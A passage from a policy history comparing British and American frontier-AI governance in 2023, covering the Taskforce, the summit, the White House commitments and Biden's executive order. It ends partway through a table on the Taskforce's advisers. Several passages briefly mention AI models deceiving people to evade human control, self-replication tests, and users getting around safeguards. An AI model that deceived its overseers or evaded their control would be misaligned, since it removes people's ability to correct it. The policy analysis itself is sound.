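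The reply is persuasive, but it limits what a shared language can explain. On this account, a shared language helps explain why British ministers were thinking about AI in the spring of 2023, and perhaps why they used the word "extinction", but not why they chose a testing institute and a summit over a law. That choice has to be explained by what ministers wanted and whom they met.

Even the smaller claim is hard to prove. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian MEP who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, told reporters that Sunak began seriously warning about AI only after the March letter. Before that, he said, everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". He had a reason to make the British look late, but he may have been right about the timing. However, OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, about two weeks before the letter reached the press. A minister who became worried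 in April could have been reacting to the letter, to the model, or to a conversation with somebody who built such models. None of these studies separates the effect of shared media from those other causes or examines what ministers or their advisers read.

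## How Sunak's government changed course, March to June 2023

Rishi Sunak's government published its plans for regulating AI on 29 March 2023, just as newspapers were reporting the letter that called for a pause in AI development. Ten weeks later, at the White House with President Biden, Sunak said they had agreed to work together on AI safety. His plans for regulation had hardly changed, but he now had a promise of early access to unreleased models, a summit to organise, and a new job for a taskforce that ministers had created mainly to help the British economy.

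### The white paper of 29 March

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to challenge harmful decisions. Existing regulators would apply them, each in its own field, so a chatbot that helped to diagnose patients would face stricter treatment than one that answered questions for a clothes shop. The government planned no new AI regulator and, to begin with, no new law. It expected to later require regulators to take account of the principles, but might not do so if the voluntary system worked.

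The March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, illustrated the risks of AI with six invented cases, including a fake pornographic video, a biased credit check and a household device that records conversations. None involved a system that people could no longer control. The paper mentioned existential risk from AGI in one sentence, in a box, as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a proposed central team would monitor. It added in the next paragraph that the government's approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk".

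They also judged it "premature" to take specific action on large language models, but raised the possibility of requiring developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The Biden executive order created a similar duty seven months later. British officials may have taken the idea from researchers whose work people in both governments were reading.

### A taskforce to promote AI

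The government first announced the Foundation Model Taskforce before the white paper, in a review of foreign and defence policy on 13 March. (A foundation model is a general-purpose system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that companies can adapt to many tasks.) The announcement also came before the release of GPT-4 and the pause letter, so neither can have prompted it.

On 24 April ministers gave the Taskforce £100 million for computing infrastructure and for using AI in public services, with the first trials due within six months. The UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, is mostly about economic growth. In it, ministers said they wanted "sovereign" British AI capabilities and cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth.

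This plan already included safety. Ministers hoped to make Britain "a global standard bearer for AI safety", and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, promised that the Taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability. Her reason was that the public and businesses would not adopt AI unless they trusted it. She did not mention extinction or loss of control. Because British documents used the word "safety" both before and after the change of course, the shift in its meaning is easy to miss.

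The April plan looks like British industrial policy. The US government had no similar body for ministers to copy, and people who feared an AI catastrophe are unlikely to have designed a programme to spread the technology through the public sector. Evidence of outside influence has to come from the following eight weeks, when the Taskforce's purpose changed.

### Two meetings in May

The White House was first to bring the company heads together, on 4 May, when Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Biden joined them briefly. The White House listed risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values in its account of the meeting, but not extinction. It also announced $140 million for research institutes, and several companies agreed to open their models to public testing at a hackers' conference in August. At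 a Senate hearing on 16 May, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for AI regulation, according to CryptoSlate's *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak considering new rules to regulate AI* (2023).

Sunak met Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 24 May, 20 days after the White House meeting. Two days later he met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who had also been at the White House. The Daily Mail's *Rishi and Google plot ways to police AI* (2023) quotes Downing Street as saying they discussed the balance between guardrails and innovation.

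Sunak was not necessarily following Harris's example, because Altman was touring Europe that week and also met the French president and the Spanish prime minister. Neither of their governments went on to build its AI policy around extreme risks, so a visit from Altman was evidently not enough to produce the British policy.

The wording of the British statement was new. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), Sunak and his visitors discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They also discussed voluntary safety measures and international cooperation, which the government thought Britain was well placed to lead. The statement was otherwise reassuring, defending the white paper and promising that AI would "improve life dramatically".

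The phrase "existential threats" does not appear to have come from Washington, since the White House had used nothing like it after its own meeting. The companies may have suggested it, because the statement was joint. But British officials had already written about "existential risks" in March, in a box deep in a white paper, so they did not need to get the term from the companies. Two months later, similar wording appeared in a statement in the Prime Minister's name.

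TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account, based partly on two people with knowledge of the meeting. After polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his guests by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But that declaration, the extinction statement, came out six days after the meeting. Sunak may have known about it in advance, or TIME's sources may have merged two memories.

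If the story is broadly right, Sunak was already worried about AI when he met the company heads that day, so they did not have to persuade him. But a declaration from San Francisco that they had signed had apparently contributed to his worry, so the companies may have influenced him before the meeting.

TIME also reports that Sunak got all three to agree to let the Taskforce test their models before release. Testing other people's models for dangers had not been part of the Taskforce's job in April. Britain was the first country to reach such an agreement, and the US institute signed comparable ones with OpenAI and Anthropic only in August 2024, so the British government cannot have copied the idea from the American one. It could have taken tests that American companies had devised and added a role for the state. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who advised Sunak on setting up the Taskforce,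 later told MPs that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, mostly by itself but with a few outside contractors (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). In the same evidence, he argued that private companies could not test properly for threats to national security because they lacked secret knowledge of the worst ones.

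### Washington and London in June

Some people at the time thought Britain was trying to export its approach. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, wrote on 7 June that Sunak was expected to pitch Britain to Biden as the ideal hub for AI regulation, and seemed to have had limited success. This judgement came slightly too early to take account of American support for Sunak's planned AI safety summit. The next day the two leaders issued the Atlantic Declaration, an economic agreement that also covered subjects such as critical minerals, clean energy and data. In it the American government welcomed his plan to hold the global summit in Britain and promised to attend. ITPro Today quotes Sunak telling reporters that the two countries were "the world's foremost democratic AI powers".

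In a London speech on 12 June, Sunak announced that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. According to TIME, his officials had negotiated this phrase without settling what it meant. In the following weeks they asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are a company's most valuable secret. The companies, which could decide how far government testing went, refused. Officials found that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. They believed that staying on good terms with the companies was more important.

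On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, who had written the essay on "God-like AI", as chair of the Taskforce. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak still put growth and public services first, but then said "we owe it to our children and our grandchildren" to make sure AI develops safely. Hogarth linked his new job to the coming summit. The government was now steering the Taskforce towards safety, as Ritchie and colleagues note, while spending the same £100 million.

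Plans for domestic regulation changed much less. Sunak was talking about a more serious danger but had not proposed a law to deal with it. After the extinction statement, Hayward (2023) pointed out in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* that the government remained "keenly light touch" and was reluctant to create a regulator or give its principles legal force. The foundation Carnegie UK (2024) wrote in its response to the white paper that events had already overtaken the plan, and described Sunak's later statements as "markedly more cautious".

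The table shows which country moved first on each point.

| Step | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a state body for the most advanced models | March 2023, with £100 million in April | November 2023 |
| Leaders meet the company heads as a group | 24 May 2023 | 4 May 2023 |
| Mentions existential risk | 29 March 2023, in one sentence; 24 May, in the Prime Minister's joint statement | Not in its account of the 4 May meeting |
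| Companies agree to public testing of their models | No equivalent in these months | 4 May 2023 |
| Companies agree to government testing before release | 24 May 2023 | August 2024 |
| Backs a global summit on AI safety | June 2023, as host | June 2023, as guest |

The Biden administration moved first on meeting company heads and on public testing, but not on the steps that made British policy distinctive. The dates are therefore evidence against the idea that Sunak took his policy from the administration. They are weaker evidence against the idea that he took it from Silicon Valley, because the Taskforce's new purpose, the access agreement and the summit all became public on or after the day he met the companies.

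### Who proposed the summit?

Accounts of the summit's origin differ. Ritchie and colleagues, citing a 2024 Politico article, write that the three company heads argued in May that Britain could lead an international summit on AI governance. According to TIME, Sunak invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning for November. Both could be true if Sunak had a loose plan and his guests encouraged it. The public statement of 24 May did not mention a summit. Clifford, who became Sunak's representative for the event, told MPs that the Prime Minister decided to hold it "in the summer". That suggests he decided after the meeting, though Clifford may have been imprecise.

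The companies were certainly thinking along these lines, since two days before the meeting OpenAI's leaders had proposed an international authority for superintelligence, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A summit would also burden the companies less than a national law. But the general idea of Britain as a host was already familiar in Westminster from the Lords' proposal of 2018.

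If the company heads suggested the summit, American companies contributed to one of the main British initiatives of 2023. But one of the three ran a company based in London, and the American government has no role in either account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also met Harris three weeks earlier, and the White House did not announce a summit, so Sunak must have had his own reasons for wanting one.

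### Britain's own reasons

One reason was the economy. Ritchie and colleagues describe a government that saw technology as a way out of high inflation, weak productivity and stagnant business investment. Like the ministers of 2022, Donelan saw Brexit as a chance to regulate differently, and she hoped that light rules would attract foreign AI companies. By the end of October 2023, ITPro Today reported, OpenAI and Anthropic had both opened London offices, and observers saw the summit as an attempt to recover influence after Brexit as well as an economic calculation. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* suggests that Sunak was also thinking about his legacy.

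These motives explain why Britain wanted a prominent role in AI, but it could have sought one by holding a summit on jobs or bias. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told reporters that Sunak chose existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7. If so, Britain took up the subject partly because its allies were not already covering it, which suggests it was not copying them. White was speaking months later, however, and officials often make past decisions sound more strategic than they were.

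DeepMind's presence in London made the ambition plausible. Ministers had boasted in the white paper of the company's success in predicting protein structures, and Sunak had the head of one leading laboratory based nearby. But DeepMind, like the Oxford researchers, had been in Britain for years without changing policy.

The Taskforce's design was the most clearly British part of the policy. Ministers said they had modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, had led during the pandemic. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence attribute that body's success to measurable aims, powers that cut across departments and a willingness to take financial risks. The AI Taskforce likewise reported directly to the Prime Minister and had an investor as its chair. Andy Burnham's government used the same model for its AI taskforce in 2026,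 so this seems to be a British habit. The design does little to explain which dangers the government chose to focus on, since it was the same in April, when the Taskforce's main job was to spread the use of AI, as in June, when its main job was becoming safety.

Clifford gave MPs a more direct reason for the focus on safety. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected models in 2024 to receive 10 to 100 times as much investment. More investment generally made models more capable, but even their developers could not predict what a new model could do. A British official could accept this argument whatever Washington thought, which makes it the best evidence from these months that Britain developed its policy independently.

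Still, the companies were best placed to know how much they would spend on their next models. Sunak seems to have had little contact with one of the three, Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, written in 2025 when he was about to take a job at the company, records only one meeting between them while he was in office, the one on 24 May. But the letter does not cover his advisers' dealings, and Clifford, according to TIME's profile of him, was on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI companies.

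## British and American documents compared, July to October 2023

After the announcements of June 2023, Rishi Sunak's officials still had to decide which AI models they were worried about and what they wanted the companies to do. The Biden administration was working on the same questions. Between July and October, the two governments, along with researchers and companies in both countries, published documents about the most advanced AI. Some phrases in these documents match closely enough to suggest copying.

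### The term "frontier AI"

In April 2023 British ministers were still using the term "foundation models". AI developers already used "frontier" loosely for the best systems of the day. In May a paper on testing for extreme risks, led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, defined a frontier model as one that was close to or above the average ability of the most capable existing models and that differed from other models in its scale, design or mix of abilities.

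Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) turned the term into a category for regulators. The paper is hard to classify as British or American. Eight of its 24 authors listed an organisation based in Britain, such as Google DeepMind or Cambridge's existential risk centre, and 16 listed one in the United States, such as OpenAI, Microsoft or Harvard. Three listed both, including Markus Anderljung, who worked for the Centre for the Governance of AI and a Washington think tank, and who later co-wrote the history of British AI regulation with Ritchie. The remaining three authors worked at Canadian organisations.

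Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI as "highly capable foundation models" that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A model might qualify if it could help a non-expert to make a new chemical weapon, for example, or escape human control by deceiving people. It did not need to have shown such an ability already. The authors gave three reasons for acting early:

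1. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and may overlook a dangerous ability even after testing.
2. Safeguards on a released model can fail, because users keep finding ways around them.
3. If somebody steals or publishes a model, copies can spread too widely for anyone to recall them.

A regulator who waited for harm would therefore be too late. The authors wanted developers to assess a model's risks and let outside experts examine it before release, and they wanted governments to make sure developers did so.

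They admitted that their definition was awkward to apply, because a regulator would have to judge how likely a model was to be dangerous before knowing whether the rules covered it. Some of them would have preferred to define frontier AI as any work that pushed general AI abilities past the existing limit, whether or not it looked dangerous.

The White House was the next to use the word "frontier", in a set of company promises it published on 21 July. Several of the promises applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the companies also agreed to set up or join a forum on "frontier AI safety". Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developing safety standards and sharing what they learned. They defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced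 existing ones and "can perform a wide variety of tasks". Their definition, unlike the one in Anderljung's paper, did not mention danger.

Britain officially adopted the word "frontier" on 7 September, when the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, explained the change in his first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). He wrote that more capable models might increase the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that he did not want AI companies "marking their own homework". The government told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the Taskforce's job of "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI".

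On the same day, UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, defined frontier AI as "highly capable foundation models" with dangerous capabilities that could "severely threaten public safety and global security". This is Anderljung and colleagues' definition with a few words moved. UKTN did not give a source, though a government press release seems likely. The Taskforce had a link to the paper, since one of the paper's 24 authors, Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, was joining the Taskforce on secondment.

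If the government did use that definition, it soon replaced it. Later in September, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that could handle a "wide variety of tasks" and were at least as capable as the best existing models. The new definition left out danger and replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models", a phrase that Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately avoided because the EU was using it in its draft law.

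The new British wording is very close to that of the Frontier Model Forum. Both definitions refer to a "wide variety of tasks" and compare models with the most advanced existing ones. Officials more or less acknowledged this, writing that their definition built on ones used by "various civil society and corporate actors". They did not mention any other government. GO-Science, the British government's science office, later called it "the government's chosen definition", which also suggests officials had picked from several.

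The definitions differed in whether they covered GPT-4. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's October 2023 discussion paper for the summit, included it by giving the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples of frontier AI. The White House promises on particular models excluded it, because they covered only models more powerful than any already released. Anderljung and colleagues thought existing models did not yet appear dangerous enough to meet their definition, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation could be.

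The British version was the easiest to apply, since an official could compare a new model with its rivals without first proving it was a threat. It may also have been easier for the companies to accept. But it included no reason to treat the most advanced models differently, so officials had to supply one separately, by naming two categories of risk as the focus of the summit: misuse, such as help with a biological attack, and loss of control.

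### The White House commitments and the British list

Seven companies made the White House commitments. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises under the headings of safety, security and trust.

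Britain published its own list on 27 October, a few days before the summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government had asked leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes good practice in each area to help readers judge the companies' answers. The table matches the two lists and keeps their original numbering.

| White House commitment, 21 July | British practice, 27 October | Comparison |
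|---|---|---|
| 1. Have insiders and outsiders probe models for dangers ("red-teaming") | 2. Model evaluations and red teaming | Altered: Britain adds tests during training and fuller access for outside testers |
| 2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments; 6. Publish reports on what models can and cannot do | 3. Model reporting and information sharing | Altered: Britain merges the two and adds reports to government before training |
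| 3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | 4. Security controls including securing model weights | Same, in more detail |
| 4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance with prizes | 5. Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Altered: Britain is less sure that rewards suit AI models |
| 5. Mark AI-made sound and images | 6. Identifiers of AI-generated material | Altered: Britain adds text, but mostly asks for research |
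| 7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and privacy | 7. Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Altered: Britain gives more space to controllability, crime and cybersecurity |
| 8. Build frontier AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change | None | Only American |
| None | 1. Responsible capability scaling | Only British |
| None | 8. Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Only British |
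| None | 9. Data input controls and audits | Only British |

Seven of the eight American promises have a British counterpart. The British practices come in the same order, once the two American promises about sharing and publishing information are merged. British officials partly acknowledged the borrowing. They wrote that "many leading companies committed to" six of the practices "in July 2023", but did not say that the commitments were made to the White House. None of the seven footnotes cites the American text, and the PDF version does not link to it in that passage.

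One similarity in wording is strong evidence that the documents are connected. The White House asked companies to test whether a model makes it easier to attempt "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use", and specified biological, chemical and radiological risks. British officials wanted tests for abilities that help with "developing, designing, acquiring, or using biological, chemical, or radiological weapons". Both texts list the same four activities in the same order, and both omit nuclear weapons, which most such lists include. Shared terms like "red-teaming" and "model weights" are much weaker evidence because they are used throughout the industry.

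The British drafters almost certainly worked from the American text or from a draft that both governments had seen. The Biden administration had consulted about 20 governments, including Britain's, on the commitments before publishing them, so some of the wording could have started in London, though there is no sign that it did.

The British officials cited *Frontier AI Regulation* in a footnote about training data that might make a model more dangerous. They also thanked six British and four American organisations. The British ones included the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute. The American ones included RAND and the Future of Life Institute, but no government agency. The White House had asked companies to test whether a model could "self-replicate". The British paper called this "autonomous replication and adaptation", the phrase used by ARC Evals, a Californian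 non-profit working with the Taskforce. The British text thus drew on the White House for its outline and on the research community for much of the detail.

### What Britain added

The longest British addition was responsible capability scaling, which officials put first. A company following it would decide in advance what level of danger it would not accept, and what it would do if a model reached that level. Suppose a developer worries about cyberattacks. It would:

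1. choose a test result that would show a model could seriously help an attacker;
2. decide what protection such a model would need, for example tighter security or limits on who could use it;
3. test the model during training and again before release;
4. tell the government if the model passed the threshold;
5. pause development or release if the protection was not ready.

The idea was new to government policy, but Anthropic had published the first company policy of this kind in September, and Anderljung and colleagues had proposed something similar in July. Their scale of risk levels ranged from a safe chatbot that could answer schoolchildren's biology questions to an assistant that could design a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and order its manufacture without help. They thought a developer should not release the second kind of system and should consider deleting it.

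The British paper also covered outside testing in more detail. The White House promised "external" red-teaming but left the arrangements largely to the companies. The British paper listed what testers would need, including enough time, the ability to retrain the model, and a version without safeguards. Testers who see only the protected version cannot tell what someone might do with the model after stealing it or getting around its safeguards. Such testing was close to the Taskforce's own work, so the British government had a practical reason to specify these needs.

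Some of the other British changes were more cautious. The American companies had promised to develop and deploy watermarks or other ways of marking AI-made sound and images. British officials mostly suggested further research, warning that people could remove many watermarks. They also doubted that paying people to find flaws would work as well for AI models as for ordinary software, because it can be unclear what counts as a flaw or how to fix it.

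The two lists also differed in status. The American list contained promises the companies had made, though no court would enforce them. The British list was a "potential menu" and explicitly did not recommend any particular combination of practices. On the day the British list was published, six companies published their own policies. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, they were Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Inflection was therefore the only one of the seven companies on the White House list that had not answered the British request.

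The two governments also described what should come next differently. The White House called voluntary promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The British paper presented its list as an example of the flexible approach in the March white paper, and warned against stifling innovation. Later readers sometimes overlooked this difference. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, cites the British list in a footnote alongside the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order, although the list, unlike the other two, bound nobody.

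### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, three days after Britain published its list. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot ordinarily create new duties for private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. This let him require information from AI developers without a new law from Congress.

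The order, which the government published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. A company developing a sufficiently powerful model, or planning to, had to tell the government about:

- its training plans and how it protected the training process from attack;
- who held the model's weights and how the company guarded them;
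- the results of its red-team tests and what it had done about any dangers.

Until the standards agency NIST wrote guidance on testing, companies had to report any test results they had on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The order measured how powerful a model was by the number of operations used to train it. An operation is a single arithmetical step, such as multiplying two numbers. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Such models can be much smaller than chatbots and still be useful for designing a pathogen. Both thresholds were provisional, and the Commerce Department could replace them.

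Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The provisional threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast connections. A cluster of that size, running at its full theoretical speed, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11 and a half days, to train a model at the reporting threshold. Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed, so a month would be more realistic. With both thresholds, the government would learn about the largest models and the clusters that could train them.

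The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Britain's October list had nothing comparable.

These reporting duties did not give the government power to license a model or block its release. If a company's model did alarmingly well in a bioweapons test, the company had to disclose the result and any steps it had taken, but the reporting rules did not stop it from releasing the model immediately.

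### Where the order's definition came from

The order defines 33 terms, but "frontier AI" is not one of them. It calls a potentially dangerous model a "dual-use foundation model", meaning one that has both civilian and military or other harmful uses. The definition includes some technical features, such as at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but it depends mainly on danger. The model must perform very well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that threaten security, the economy or public health.

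The three examples of such tasks closely follow the list in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Anderljung and colleagues had given four:

- helping a non-expert to "design and synthesize" biological or chemical weapons;
- producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals;
- carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks;
- "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation".

The order omits disinformation but keeps the other three. It refers to non-experts who "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons, and to "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last phrase is so unusual that the similarity is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

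The threshold of 10^26 operations also appears in the July paper. Anderljung and colleagues offered it as an example of a simple rule and estimated that training at that scale would cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone. A round number is weaker evidence of borrowing than a distinctive phrase, since people in Washington could have chosen it independently. But the same paper contains both the number and the phrase, and it also argues for requiring companies to report on their work.

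A paper by researchers in Britain, the United States and Canada seems to have shaped American policy more directly than it shaped the final British definition, as one would expect from the common-source explanation. Some of the order's key wording came from people at institutions in Oxford, Cambridge and London as well as San Francisco and Washington, which makes it harder to treat the order as purely American thinking that Britain might later have imported.

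### Civil rights, workers and privacy

The reporting duties for model developers and cluster owners fill less than one page of the 36-page order. Sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy take up about eight pages. Biden's opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination and the displacement of workers before national security, and one of the order's eight guiding principles is "advancing equity and civil rights".

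These sections gave the attorney general a year to report on the use of AI in sentencing, parole, bail and predictive policing. The Labor Department had to write guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when using AI in hiring, and to publish advice for employers on job losses and monitoring staff. The housing department had to explain how landlords' automated screening of tenants might break the law. People denied certain public benefits by a computer were to be able to appeal to a human.

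On privacy, Biden told officials to examine the personal data that federal agencies bought from brokers. He also told the National Science Foundation to draw on the results of a joint American and British prize for privacy-protecting technology. The two governments were therefore already cooperating on AI and privacy, which had little to do with extreme risks.

Most of these instructions applied to the government itself. Biden asked departments for reports, guidance and plans, and often only encouraged independent regulators to act. Landlords and employers had no new legal duties on the day he signed the order. So although its sections on everyday harms were much longer than the part on frontier models, they put less direct pressure on companies.

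British officials gave bias, misinformation and mass automation a smaller place in frontier policy than Biden did in his order. In their introduction to the summit, they wrote that these harms were serious but were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own policies, which in Britain meant the March white paper and the existing regulators. This allowed the summit to concentrate on misuse and loss of control. The October list of company practices was broader than the summit. In it, officials asked companies to test for discrimination, check their training data for bias, and study unemployment and other effects on society.

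Sunak's government adopted much of the American list of safety practices but with a different emphasis, which would be odd if it had been taking its priorities from the White House. By October, American officials had been writing about AI and civil rights for at least a year, since the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the July commitments mentioned bias and discrimination several times.

### A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations

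At Anderljung and colleagues' prices, a company that trained a general-purpose language model with 5 × 10^25 operations in late 2023 would have spent around $50 million on computing. British and American policy would have differed on whether the model was covered.

Under the Biden order, the company would not have had to report the model, because training it had used only half of the 10^26 operations that triggered the duty. The model might still have met the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model if it was good at designing weapons, but the provisional reporting rule depended on the number of operations. If the company had trained the model mainly on DNA sequences, the threshold would have been 10^23 operations, and the model would have used 500 times that number.

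Under the British definition, the model would probably have counted as frontier AI. The definition had no numerical threshold, so an official would have asked whether the model could perform a wide variety of tasks and whether it matched the best models of the day. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, and a model trained with more than twice as many would normally have been at least as capable, unless the company had trained it badly. But the company would have had no legal duty as a result, and could have refused a government request to see its safety policy.

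British officials excluded powerful but specialised systems from their definition, so it would not have covered even a large DNA model. They gave AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as an example of an excluded system, but accepted that a few specialised systems might be dangerous enough to discuss at the summit. The American order treated such systems more precisely by setting a separate threshold for biological data.

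The EU's AI Act would have covered the general-purpose model and imposed legal duties on its developer. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and this model had used five times that. The developer would have to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, unless it could persuade the European Commission that the model did not pose systemic risk. However, European negotiators agreed on the threshold only in December 2023, and the duties did not apply until August 2025. In October 2023, therefore, no binding rules would have covered the model on either side of the Atlantic.

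Each method has a weakness that shows up over time. According to the British discussion paper, better algorithms had roughly halved the computing needed for a given result each year. If that continued, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would need 5 × 10^25 in 2024 and 2.5 × 10^25 in 2025. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model a year later and fall below the American threshold. Anderljung and colleagues had foreseen this and suggested lowering the threshold over time.

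The British definition has the opposite problem, because its standard rises as the best models improve. By December 2026 a model of this size is far behind them and no longer counts as frontier AI, even though it is as capable as it was in 2023. The American order no longer applies either, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so only the European threshold still covers the model.

### How far the parallels go

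*Frontier AI Regulation* had called for governments to introduce safety standards, a way for officials to see what developers were doing, and a means of enforcing the standards, possibly through licences. These three proposals are a useful measure of how far each government had gone by the end of October.

The two policies were closest on standards, which both governments had started to develop. Biden told NIST to write guidelines for testing, while British officials published a list of possible safety practices. The British text was arguably more detailed, since NIST had not yet published its guidelines.

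The British and American governments wanted similar information about what developers were doing but asked for it in different ways. In its list, the British government suggested that companies tell it about a model's purpose, data and expected computing use before training, give updates during training, and report dangerous abilities. Much of this resembles the American reporting duty, and some of it goes further, such as the suggestion that companies justify a training run before starting it. Companies could ignore the British suggestions, but American law required those above the threshold to report.

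The July paper had warned that licences could concentrate power in the biggest companies, and that voluntary promises were unlikely to be enough. Both governments heeded the first warning and did not adopt licensing, at least for the time being, but Britain still relied on voluntary promises.

The difference over legal duties was probably a matter of choice. Sunak's party had a comfortable majority in the House of Commons, so he could have asked Parliament for a reporting law, and his government's white paper in March had raised the idea of a threshold based on computing power. Biden faced a divided Congress and had to use a law written for wartime industry to impose his stronger duty.

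British policy in these months is difficult to describe as a copy of American policy. The list of company practices is the part most likely to have been borrowed directly from Washington, and the evidence for that is strong. But the British definition of frontier AI resembles the companies' wording more than the American government's. Britain also emphasised misuse and loss of control and left discrimination and jobs mainly to other processes, a narrower focus than in anything the White House published that year.

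## The dispute over advisers and funders

Critics of Rishi Sunak's AI policy thought it focused on misuse and loss of control because he was listening to people who already had those priorities, many of whom had worked for AI companies or had ties to effective altruism. In September 2023 Politico published Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley Doomers Are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. The article raised concerns about, among other things, the Alignment Research Center, the Californian non-profit whose testing team, ARC Evals, was working with the Taskforce. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* later cited the article when arguing that fears about existential risk had often drawn attention away from the harm companies were already doing.

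The argument is strongest when it does not allege a plot, because Britain could have adopted Californian priorities without anyone deceiving a minister. When Ian Hogarth took over the Taskforce in June 2023, his department employed only one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April, so ministers had to look elsewhere for expertise. Many of the people who had studied the dangers of AI had worked for the companies building it, or relied on grants from a few donors who feared it could cause human extinction. They would naturally recommend colleagues they trusted and tests they knew how to run.

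The Taskforce's hiring fits this account. By September, according to the UK government, it had researchers with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and three American safety organisations, and most of its outside partners were American. Before the Bletchley summit, The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that the government had also dismissed a board of eight independent experts once expected to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms.

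### The named advisers

The most detailed charges came from The Citizens, a non-profit group of journalists, which published a report on the Taskforce shortly before the summit. Byline Times ran a version of it as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The table separates the links The Citizens documented from what it inferred.

| Adviser | Documented link | Inference |
|---|---|---|
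| Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the advisory board | DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman invested in his company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017 and 2022 | His connections may have helped him get the job |
| Paul Christiano, board member | Worked at OpenAI until 2021; was advising Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 | He might still have had a financial interest in OpenAI |
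| David Krueger, researcher | Received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism | The government chose him over experts with a different outlook |
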